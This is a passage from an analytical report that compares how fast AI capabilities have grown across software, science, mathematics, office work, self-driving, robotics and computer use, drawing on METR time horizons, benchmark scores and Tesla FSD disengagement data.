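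The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. In METR's timed attempts, people completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) acknowledges that if these estimates are consistently too long or too short, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) gives some reassurance about the growth rate. It reanalysed the trend allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon, so it doesn't affect the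 growth rate, but an error that grows with task length would. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

In 2026, AI systems began to exceed the range that METR's tasks could measure well. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, along with its warning about horizons above 16 hours. In early September, METR's page still listed no horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Time Horizon 1.1 can therefore show how fast software ability grew until about spring 2026, but is a poor guide to the pace since then.

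METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), presented new evaluations of abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the systems were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that the systems were better at coding than at judgement in late 2026, but a single round of tests can't show whether the gap is closing.

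AI may also be improving faster on benchmarks than on the work companies do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company. He says the horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly on these internal tasks between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-run trend, but they cover ordinary research work, which METR's self-contained tasks only partly represent.

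### Test scores in software repair, science and mathematics

Data on human completion times isn't good enough to estimate a horizon for many tests, so their history consists of scores. One of the steepest rises was on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark. The score went from 60% to nearly 100% in one year, according to the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). That is a gain of 2.5 in log-odds if the final score was 95%, or 4.2 if it was 99%.

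The scores are also hard to join into a longer history. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence on AI and human experts, cites the previous year's AI Index for a one-year gain of 67.3 points on SWE-bench. That gain must have ended at 67.3% or higher, but the later rise starts from 60%, so the two editions of the index must have used different versions of the test, different systems or overlapping periods.

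Memorisation may explain part of the rise. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which models received only the description of a bug and had to name the file that contained it. They succeeded far more often on software from the benchmark than on other software, which suggests they had seen the benchmark's code in training. Leaked solutions and weak tests may also have inflated success rates several times over. The AI systems probably improved at repairing software, but by less than their scores rose.

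Scores on science questions rose about as dramatically. When researchers created GPQA in late 2023, the best model scored 39% and experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes the experts later recognised. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024, a gain of 2.4 in log-odds over the best 2023 model. GPQA questions have four options, so correcting for guessing lowers the two models' scores to about 19% and 84% and raises the gain to 3.1.

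With METR's default slope of 0.6, that would be about five doublings in little more than a year, or one every two and a half months. This rate is within the range METR reported for mathematics, science and code. However, the conversion is doubtful because longer questions were barely harder than short ones for systems scoring near the top of GPQA. The rise in the score is better supported, since Margondai and colleagues report that an independent audit of GPQA Diamond found most of its questions valid.

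The same pace can look slower on newer and harder tests. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the AI Index, reports a one-year gain of 30 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions meant to be hard for AI, compared with 49 points on GPQA. But a rise from 10% to 40%, for instance, would be a gain of 1.8 in log-odds, or about three-quarters of GPQA's uncorrected gain, so the difference in points exaggerates the difference in pace.

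The International Mathematical Olympiad uses new problems each year, which avoids the problem of memorisation. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 a year later, enough for gold. Each of the six problems is worth seven points, so the gain amounts to one more solved problem, or only 0.9 in log-odds.

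The change in test conditions, which the scores don't reflect, was probably more important than the extra problem solved. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. In 2025, Gemini Deep Think worked from the ordinary text and finished within the human time limit.

The 2026 AI Index reports that several models now match or exceed human baselines in competition mathematics and PhD-level science. These tests are close to saturation, so researchers have to measure further progress on harder ones, which usually have no results from before 2025.

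### Thousands of office tasks

Most of the benchmarks so far have answers that a program can check, but someone with experience usually has to judge office work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected such judgments on a large scale in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*.

The study started with 18,786 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save workers at least 10% of their time on 11,768 of them. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks, and 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and about 61,000 ratings.

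The raters were US residents with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each one confirmed that an example was realistic, rated five models' answers on a scale from 1 to 9, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers didn't tell them that the answers came from AI. The study counts a rating of 7 or more as a success, meaning that a manager would accept the answer without edits. After checking for careless or contradictory responses, the researchers replaced about 43% of the data they first collected.

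Across all 41 models, 60% of the answers were usable without edits. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success varied less between kinds of work than one might expect from the uneven results on other benchmarks:

| Job family | Usable without edits | Average task length |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69% | 5 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 65% | 4 hours |
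| Office and administrative support | 64% | 3 hours |
| Education and library | 61% | 8 hours |
| Management | 56% | 17 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 56% | 14 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 56% | 20 hours |
| Legal | 50% | 10 hours |

Repair work ranks first because the study includes only tasks with a substantial written part, so a model might have to explain how to diagnose a faulty pump but not fix one. Computer and mathematical jobs, whose skills are closest to the benchmarks where AI does best, rank near the bottom, though their tasks are also among the longest. With a few exceptions, newer models improved by broadly similar amounts across job families, so the study shows little sign that the job families where AI was weaker were catching up quickly.

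The study's two measures of speed seem to conflict. Frontier models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across task lengths, success rose by a seemingly gradual 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, but the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, slightly faster than METR's software horizon has grown since 2024.

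Both figures follow from an unusually flat slope. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27. The doubling time can be worked out from that slope and the rise from 60% to 70%:

gain in log-odds = 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44 in 15 months, or 0.35 a year

slope per doubling of task length = 0.27 × log₁₀ 2 = 0.08

doublings per year = 0.35 ÷ 0.08 = 4.4

doubling time = 12 ÷ 4.4 = 2.7 months

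With METR's usual slope of 0.6, the same gain of 0.35 in log-odds would be only about 0.6 doublings a year, or a doubling time of just over 20 months. A system with that slope but a doubling time of 2.7 months would go from 60% to 96% success in a year on tasks of a fixed length.

On the researchers' curve for frontier models, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 67% on six-minute tasks to 57% on tasks of the median length (just under three hours) and 44% on tasks of about five days. If the curve were as steep as METR's, a system that succeeded on 67% of six-minute tasks would succeed on only about 10% of three-hour tasks. Because the curve is so flat, the time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. In 2024, frontier models succeeded on 60% of 90-minute tasks, but their 80% horizon stayed below about five minutes throughout the study.

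Mertens and colleagues warn that if the curve were almost level, a tiny upward shift would produce an extremely short doubling time while automating almost nothing more. They therefore prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates. The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. The doubling time is shorter for answers better than an average worker's, at 1.6 months, than for answers that are merely usable. But failures take 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve at the higher standard, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years at the lower one.

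When the researchers fitted their curve to METR's software data, success fell by 1.08 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in task length, four times as steeply as in office work. METR's own estimate is steeper still, at 0.6 per doubling (about 2 per tenfold increase), probably because the researchers' fit puts weak and strong systems on a single curve. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks made little difference. Errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten the office-work curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap, which the researchers consider implausible. They think the gap more likely arises because METR's tasks have fixed right answers, while office tasks often allow many acceptable ones.

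Errors in the ratings could also flatten the curve. If raters misjudged a random fifth of answers, a system that never failed would score 80% and one that always failed would score 20%. It is also unclear whether the longest tasks would really take several days. GPT-5 described each example in about 150 words, and it is hard to see how an answer of at most 700 words could replace that much work. Some raters may have given the time for the whole job when the answer covered only part of it. The researchers note that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit seldom constrained the models, but this doesn't show that the tasks were that long.

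OpenAI's GDPval benchmark shows faster improvement in office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations and each require a finished piece of work. They then compared AI and human results without knowing which was which. Margondai and colleagues report that the best 2025 model matched or beat the human expert on just under half of the tasks, roughly three times the performance of the 2024 generation. If that means a rise from about 16% to 48%, the gain is 1.6 in log-odds, more than four times the yearly gain in the MIT study.

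The two studies may measure different kinds of progress. The 2024 models already did well on the MIT study's short written answers but much less well on GDPval's finished products, so they had different weaknesses left to fix. GDPval's graders agreed with one another only to a limited extent, and OpenAI ran the test on its own models. The MIT study is independent and covers far more kinds of work, which makes it the better guide to written office tasks in general. But its examples don't involve opening files, using software or dealing with colleagues, so it can't show how fast AI is improving at work that does.

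### The rates side by side

The table gives each rate on the scale that its data support, with the main reason for caution.

| Field and test | Period | Improvement | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: Mock AIME | Up to mid-2025 | Horizon doubled about every 3 months | METR calculated the human times from the exam's time limit |
| Mathematics: International Olympiad | 2024 to 2025 | 67% to 83% of points (+0.9 log-odds) | Systems worked under stricter conditions in 2025 |
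| Science: GPQA | Late 2023 to December 2024 | 39% to 88% (+2.4 log-odds) | The test is now saturated |
| Expert knowledge: Humanity's Last Exam | One year | +30 points | No human times |
| Software: METR's tasks | Since 2019 | Horizon doubled every 6.4 months | Mixes old and new task sets |
| Software: METR's tasks | Since 2023 | Horizon doubled every 4.3 months | 5.4 months on the original tasks |
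| Software: METR's tasks | Since 2024 | Horizon doubled every 2.9 months | 3.6 months on the original tasks |
| Software repair: SWE-bench Verified | One year | 60% to nearly 100% | Models had probably memorised some of the code |
| Office work: MIT FutureTech | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 60% to 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (+0.35 log-odds a year) | The 2.7-month doubling time reflects a very flat slope |
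| Office work: GDPval | 2024 to 2025 models | Roughly tripled, to just under 50% (about +1.6 log-odds) | OpenAI tested its own models |

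## How fast has self-driving improved, and do other physical tasks follow it?

Tesla's driving software improved more slowly than any other system in METR's July 2025 comparison, with its horizon doubling about 0.6 times a year. Driving was the only field for which METR used results from everyday use instead of a benchmark, so the estimate depends on who drove, where they went and what they chose to report.

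### Converting miles into a time horizon

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver watches the road. According to *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025), Tesla has never released its internal results. METR therefore used the FSD Community Tracker, a website where Tesla owners report disengagements, which are times when they have to take over. Contributors log problems on the car's screen as they happen, and the site recognises the most active contributors each week (Fortune, 2025).

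METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success on a one-hour task. It left out software versions with few city or highway miles, gave city and highway driving equal weight, and assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. At those speeds, a mile takes two minutes in the city and one on the highway, or 1.5 minutes on average. A version that covers 100 miles between disengagements therefore drives for an average of 150 minutes without one.

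The horizon is shorter than that average. If a disengagement is equally likely in every minute of driving, the chance of lasting t minutes without one is:

success = exp(−t / m)

If m is the average time between disengagements, the chance of driving for time t without one falls to 50% when t = m × ln 2, or about 0.69m. An average of 150 minutes therefore gives a horizon of 104 minutes.

Weighting highway and city driving equally matters because FSD has improved faster on highways. In January 2025, Elon Musk praised tracker data showing that FSD's highway distance between critical interventions had risen from 85 miles on version 12.5 to 724 on version 13.2. Hetzner reports that the city distance rose only from 21 miles to 40. For a driver who covers equal distances on both, the average rises from 34 miles to 76, a 2.2-fold gain, compared with 8.5-fold on highways alone.

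### Tesla since mid-2025

METR's comparison came out before version 14 of FSD. In 2026 the blogger Roth found faster growth in the tracker's data. The average distance between critical disengagements was 128 miles for version 10, 208 for version 11, 209 for version 12, 395 for version 13 and 1,051 for one build of version 14. By June 2026, the average for version 14 as a whole was 1,950 miles. Roth fitted a trend that gives the newest versions the most weight and got a doubling time of 0.97 years.

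Other reports give similar distances. Fortune put the same build of version 13 at about 340 miles in July 2025. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* gives about 400 miles for version 13, and a later Electrek article gives "a couple thousand miles" for version 14. But most of these figures come from the same tracker, so they confirm that Roth read the data correctly but don't show that the volunteers are typical drivers.

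The doubling time is less certain than the distances. Roth dates the version 13 build to mid-2024, but Fortune reports that Tesla released it in May 2025. If the later date is right, the distance doubled about once every two years between versions 10 and 13, then grew fivefold in about 13 months. Over the whole period it doubled every 13 to 14 months. Doubling once a year is a fair summary of the past four years, but it averages slow growth over most of that time with a large gain from one release.

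Roth and METR also measured different things. Roth counted only critical disengagements, which the tracker defines as safety problems, such as running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. METR describes its data simply as distances between disengagements, a category that also includes non-critical cases such as choosing the wrong lane. The two measures diverge sharply in the data Roth extracted:

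| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement | Drives with a critical disengagement | Drives with any disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 7.8% | 43% |
| 12.5 | 273 | 6.8% | 26% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 3.5% | 20% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 0.2% | 16% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 1.0% | 36% |

Between versions 13.2 and 14.2, the share of drives with a critical disengagement fell by two-thirds. The share with any disengagement hardly changed, then doubled in version 14.3, an increase Roth blames on a single faulty build. Safety problems have become much rarer, but an update of METR's series using its original method might show little progress since version 13.

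Mixing the two measures may also explain a conflict between sources. Hetzner reports a city distance of 21 miles for version 12.5 and 40 miles for version 13.2, compared with 129 and 217 in Roth's data. Roth's figures are five to six times as large for both versions, which looks more like a difference in what was counted than like chance. The distance grew by a similar factor between versions in both sources, 1.9 in Hetzner's figures and 1.7 in Roth's.

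Driver behaviour could distort either measure. METR notes that people may use FSD only in conditions they know it can handle. The later Electrek article describes its writer becoming complacent after hundreds of miles without having to intervene, despite having preached caution for over a decade. A less attentive driver may miss errors that would once have led to a disengagement, which would raise the recorded distance even if the software stayed the same.

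### The version 14.1 spike

The 9,263 miles for version 14.1 is far higher than the figures for the versions before and after it. Electrek first reported only 732 miles per critical disengagement for version 14, based on just over 4,000 miles of driving, which implies about six critical disengagements. With so few, the 95% range for the true average, from chance alone, is about 340 to 2,000 miles. The data were therefore consistent with anything from no improvement on version 13 to a fourfold improvement or more.

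The tracker's figure for version 14.1 then rose to about 20 times that of version 13.2. When Tesla released version 14.2 widely, with a free trial for about 1.5 million vehicles, the average fell to 1,642 miles. A reader of the chart could easily have concluded that the new software was more than five times worse.

Roth considered three explanations:

- **Inexperienced users had joined.** Excluding people with under 50 recorded miles left the results for versions 14.2 and 14.3 unchanged, so newcomers don't explain why those versions scored lower.
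- **The software had got worse.** Among 17 people with usable data on both version 13 and version 14, the average share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence, since the comparison is with version 13 and not version 14.1. It also leaves out anyone who had no critical disengagements on one of the versions.
- **The early figure was a fluke.** Version 14.1 went to a small early-access group whose drives were unusually clean, and the average fell as more data came in.

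Roth favours the last explanation, regression to the mean within a single series. It is probably right, because the readings before and after the peak were far lower. But the evidence has gaps. Roth describes the margin of error for version 14.1 as extremely wide, yet the plotted range runs only from 9,138 to 9,388 miles, which is implausibly narrow for a small sample. If the six or so early disengagements were still in the record, an average of 9,263 miles would require more than 55,000 miles of driving. The tracker may also have changed which drives it included. Leaving out drivers with few miles cuts version 14.1's share of drives with a critical disengagement from 0.6% to 0.2%, which alone triples its apparent reliability.

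The share of drives with a critical disengagement rose more than fivefold, from 0.2% to 1.1%. Roth also argues that the drop was never real because the share without one barely moved, from 99.8% to 98.9%, but this is the same change, and it only looks small because most drives have no critical disengagement.

At its peak, FSD had improved by more than four doublings over version 13.2. In versions 14.2 and 14.3, the gain was about two doublings. More than half of the apparent progress disappeared within one release, but the remaining fourfold improvement is still large.

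### Waymo and the California reports

A reader of Kwa's chart objected that Tesla was the wrong company to follow, and METR agrees that Waymo is probably far ahead. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to company data reported in *Waymo* (Chowdhry, 2026). Tesla's FSD still requires a driver who is ready to take over at any moment.

Waymo's disengagement figures, from its test cars in California, go back much further than version 10 of FSD. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) gives 5,600 miles per disengagement for 2017 and 11,000 for 2018. Claims Journal (2020) gives 13,219 for 2019, and Hetzner gives 17,311 for 2023. Taken at face value, the distance roughly tripled between 2017 and 2023, doubling about every three and a half to four years. Waymo would then have started far ahead of Tesla and improved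 much more slowly, as the catch-up idea predicts.

That comparison is unreliable because the California reports miss most of what Waymo now does. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), companies must report disengagements for cars with testing permits, but not for commercial service under a deployment permit. The reports also omit tests in other states. As a company moves its most reliable cars into commercial service, the remaining test cars may be used to try new software or harder routes. The reports exclude driver-assistance systems like FSD, so they contain no comparable figures for Tesla.

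The regulator says it doesn't design the reports for comparing companies. Even one company's figures can change abruptly. Nuro, another developer, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. It recorded 103 disengagements in 2024 and 244 in 2025, too many for chance to explain the drop. The cause could be worse software, harder routes or stricter reporting. California plans to replace these reports with data on events such as system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck.

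Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts Waymo's service at about 450,000 trips a week in late 2025. It also cites Waymo's own comparison with human drivers, in which Waymo's cars had 8 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and humans would be expected to have 198 over the same distance in the same areas. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles filings to another California regulator, gives Waymo's rate as 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025. These figures support METR's view that Waymo is ahead, but crashes are much rarer than disengagements. Roth estimates that FSD has about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash, so a horizon based on major crashes would be thousands of times longer than one based on critical disengagements, even for the same car.

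Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety evidence for European regulators, reports that major collisions are 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD than when people drive Teslas manually with active safety features on. But a human supervises every FSD mile, so the figures measure the driver and the software together. Tesla also warns that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for traffic, weather or time of day.

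### Why a 50% horizon suits driving badly

A programmer can discard a failed attempt and ask the AI system to try again, which makes a 50% success rate useful for some software tasks. A car that needs rescuing on half its journeys can't run without a driver. The constant-failure formula also gives the longest drive for any other success rate p:

longest drive = m × ln(1 / p)

For version 14's average of 1,950 miles between critical disengagements, and METR's assumed speeds, the results are:

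| Chance of no critical disengagement | Longest drive |
|---|---|
| 50% | 34 hours (1,350 miles) |
| 90% | 5 hours (205 miles) |
| 99% | 29 minutes (20 miles) |
| 99.9% | 3 minutes (2 miles) |

The same system has a horizon of 34 hours or three minutes, depending on the success rate chosen. Under this formula, the horizon grows at the same speed for every success rate, so choosing 50% doesn't change the doubling time, but it does change how close driving seems to be to working without supervision. Electrek estimates that unsupervised driving would need about 10,000 miles between critical disengagements, or 2.4 more doublings. Roth assumes about 48,000 miles, or 4.6 more doublings, based on when Waymo removed its safety drivers.

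A constant failure rate is also only an approximation. In Roth's data, the system drove 2,524 miles per critical disengagement in Texas, 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. Small samples may explain some of that spread, but a national average can hide places where the system is far less reliable.

Software horizons at such high success rates are even harder to estimate. METR says that estimating a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, and that far fewer than 1% of the tasks could contain errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Driving data avoid that problem only if we assume that failures occur at a steady rate.

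A 34-hour drive isn't a 34-hour task in METR's usual sense either, because it's mostly a series of separate turns, merges and stops. Driving horizons therefore measure how often a system makes mistakes on familiar work, whereas software horizons measure how large a problem it can solve. Mathematics and driving had similar horizons in Kwa's preliminary chart, but this didn't mean AI was equally advanced at both.

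### Robots that handle objects

METR's data also included RLBench, which tests simulated robots on tasks such as picking up and stacking objects. METR assumed that each of the 18 tasks would take a person as long as its supplied demonstration. According to Stanford HAI, the best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% in 2025, a gain of 2.2 in log-odds. With METR's default slope of 0.6, that would be 3.7 doublings in three years, or about one every ten months.

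This would make progress on RLBench about twice as fast as METR's estimate for Tesla and much slower than recent progress in software. The conversion is rough because METR hasn't yet tested whether longer RLBench tasks are harder for robots. The tasks are also short, and the standard test provides 100 demonstrations of each, so a high score doesn't show that a robot could handle an unfamiliar task.

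Household work is much less advanced. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks", but the tasks were simulated. The figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 activities that survey respondents wanted robots to do. In its 2025 competition, the best team's system fully completed 12.4% of the tasks and scored about 26% with partial credit. The 12% measures ability at only one date, so it can't show whether household robots are catching up.

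Robots' scores on long chores could rise suddenly. Suppose a robot completes a ten-step chore only if every step succeeds. If each step works 81% of the time, the robot completes the chore in 12% of its attempts. Raising that 81% to 93% would let it complete the chore in 48%. Slow early progress on such a benchmark would therefore be a poor guide to later progress.

Robots' abilities vary just as widely. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed demonstrations and commercial deployments, and found that robots that mainly move around are far ahead of those that handle objects. Delivery robots, mining trucks and underwater vehicles already work commercially. Warehouse robots pick up varied items with over 99% reliability, according to roboticists interviewed for the review. But at the time of the review, no robot had assembled a complete piece of flat-pack furniture or cooked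 a full pasta dish. For laundry, the company Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items like jeans.

METR's driving method can't rank these robots because it can give a long horizon to a robot that only repeats a short task. In one of the most reliable results in the review, a system from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success, at about 60% of human speed. A person would need about a minute per napkin, so METR's usual method would treat each one as a one-minute task. If we instead treat the whole run like a drive, the robot fails once every 167 napkins and has a horizon of about two hours. METR's only horizon for a real-world household chore is about two minutes, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 making coffee. The napkin robot's horizon would be 60 times longer, even though the robot was repeating a one-minute job.

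Rivière and Denain consider adapting to new objects and places the main obstacle to wider use of robots. Among household tasks, they found good evidence that robots can adapt only for laundry folding and tidying. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it hadn't seen. Most other demonstrations used robots trained for one task in one setting, so a higher success rate the next year may only mean that the company has practised the same demonstration for longer.

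## Did computer use, which started furthest behind, catch up?

Computer use is the clearest test of whether lagging domains catch up. In METR's July 2025 comparison, the horizon for computer use was 40 to 100 times shorter than those for mathematics, science and code. Researchers have kept testing new systems on largely the same desktop tasks, so we can track progress since then.

Most of these tests use OSWorld (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop with common software such as a web browser, an email program, a spreadsheet and an image editor. For each task, the AI system receives an instruction and usually an image of the screen. It replies with a mouse or keyboard action, such as a click, then sees the result and chooses its next action. When it stops or runs out of steps, a script checks the state of the computer. For example, if the instruction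 was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script looks for them in the browser's data.

Computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks without having seen them or the software before, taking a median of 112 seconds per task. When the benchmark launched in April 2024, the best AI system completed 12.2%.

METR's comparison also included WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of everyday websites. These tasks are even shorter. On a sample of 100, the students took a median of 35 seconds and completed 88%.

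### What a two-year lag means

METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the leading fields but growing at a similar rate. The lag depends on the size of the gap and the speed of growth:

gap in doublings = log₂(longer horizon ÷ shorter horizon)

lag = gap in doublings × doubling time

A 50-fold gap is log₂ 50, or 5.6 doublings. At three doublings a year, computer use would need 1.9 years to reach the level software has today. It would need 1.8 years if the gap were 40-fold and 2.2 years if it were 100-fold.

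If both fields keep doubling at the same rate, computer use never catches up. Suppose its horizon is one minute and software's is 50 minutes. After a year in which each doubles three times, the horizons are 8 minutes and 400 minutes, still 50-fold apart. To catch up within two years, computer use would have to double about every two months while software doubled every four months.

The lag in months can also shrink without any catch-up. If the horizons in both fields go from doubling every four months to doubling every three, the gap between them remains 50-fold, but the lag falls from 23 months to 17. A fall in the ratio between the horizons is therefore a fairer test of catch-up.

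Part of the gap might have come from poor tools. METR noted that the OSWorld team attributed 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better clicking could produce a burst of progress that looked like catching up but ended once the clicks were accurate. METR doubted that poor tools explained the short horizon on WebArena, where systems can read the page's underlying structure.

### From 12% to 86%

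Scores on OSWorld rose quickly:

| Date | AI system | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | Original tasks, text description of the screen, 15 steps |
| April 2024 | Gemini Pro Vision | 5.8% | Original tasks, screenshots only, 15 steps |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | OSWorld-Verified, 50 steps |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | OSWorld-Verified, 100 steps |
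| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | OSWorld-Verified, OpenAI's own test |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | OSWorld-Verified, 100 steps |

GPT-5.4's score was the first in this table to pass the students' 72.4%. Although OpenAI ran that test itself, the official results are similar. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces them, lists a score of 72.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same month. The highest score on the list is 90.2%, for a system that can also act by writing code.

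OSWorld scores from before and after July 2025 don't form one continuous series because the test changed. On 28 July, XLANG Lab announced a major upgrade called OSWorld-Verified on the project's web page, *OSWorld*. The team repaired faulty tasks that users had reported and retested AI systems under common settings. The upgrade also lets testers leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so some scores cover 361 tasks and others 369.

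Later systems could also take more steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Extra steps helped weaker systems less. The early model Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose only from 4.4% with a limit of 15 steps to 5.0% with 100. A higher limit therefore raises recent scores more than it would have raised 2024 scores.

Image quality made a surprisingly large difference to scores. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, then 74.0% for the same model with a setting that preserves the full resolution of screenshots. The setting added 9.3 points, and GPT-5.4 scored only one point higher than that. This supports METR's suspicion that poor tools held computer use back, since clearer screenshots let a model click more accurately.

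The earliest scores are also hard to interpret because 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible, and the correct response to those is to report that they can't be done. A system that gave that response to every task would have scored about 8%, higher than the best screenshot-only system at the benchmark's launch.

### A rough estimate of the horizon

OSWorld's scores can give a rough time horizon if we treat every task as taking the median 112 seconds and assume METR's usual slope of 0.6:

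horizon = 112 seconds × 2^(log-odds of the score ÷ 0.6)

April 2024: 12.2% has log-odds of −1.97, so the horizon is about 12 seconds

March 2026: 75.0% has log-odds of 1.10, so the horizon is about 6.6 minutes

growth: (1.10 + 1.97) ÷ 0.6 = 5.1 doublings in 23 months, or one every 4.5 months

Extending the data to Claude Fable 5, which scored 86.0%, gives a horizon of about 15 minutes and almost the same doubling time. The doubling time also changes little under more consistent test conditions. With screenshots only and 15 steps, the best score rose from 5.8% in April 2024 to 42.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025, which implies that the horizon doubled every 4.3 months.

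The slope matters much more, because the calculated doubling time is proportional to it. A slope of 0.3 would give a doubling time of 2.2 months, and a slope of 1.2 would give nine months. Treating all tasks as equally long also makes growth look somewhat too slow, because OSWorld mixes short and long tasks.

The calculation is consistent with METR's fuller method in one check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.8% on OSWorld-Verified, which gives a horizon of about 57 seconds. Its horizon on METR's software tasks was an hour. That is 63 times as long, a ratio within the range METR found.

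We can now compare the two fields over time:

| Period | Software horizon | Computer-use horizon (rough) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 5 minutes (GPT-4o) | 12 seconds (GPT-4) | 26 |
| Early 2025 | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 57 seconds (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 63 |
| Early 2026 | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 6.6 minutes (GPT-5.4) | 109 |

On these figures, software pulled further ahead while computer use was catching up with people. The widening is doubtful, though, because two adjustments together could leave the gap almost unchanged. Starting from the best screenshot-only system at OSWorld's launch raises the first ratio to 67. METR's possible correction for overlong human times would cut the 12-hour horizon by 25% to 40%, which would lower the last ratio to between 65 and 82. But for computer use to have kept pace with the uncorrected software figures since spring 2024, OSWorld's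 slope would have to be about 0.4, and even lower for computer use to have gained ground.

OSWorld may also understate the newest systems' horizons. The same formula gives the computer science students, who scored 72.4%, a horizon of less than six minutes, although they can surely complete many longer tasks. The formula assumes that people and AI systems fail because tasks are too long, but some failures have other causes. Epoch AI reports in *OSWorld*, its review of the benchmark, that success often depends on interpreting ambiguous instructions, that most tasks need fewer than ten steps, and that many don't require a graphical interface. It concludes that a system that saturates OSWorld can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux, which is a much weaker claim than saying it can do a person's computer work.

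Recent progress has been slower on WebArena than on OSWorld. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, a revised version, up from 65.4% for GPT-5.2. Between the same two models, the score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 47.3% to 75.0%. The gain in log-odds was about 0.1 on WebArena and 1.2 on OSWorld. The higher image resolution may explain much of this difference, as it would help less on WebArena, where systems can also read a page's structure.

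### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

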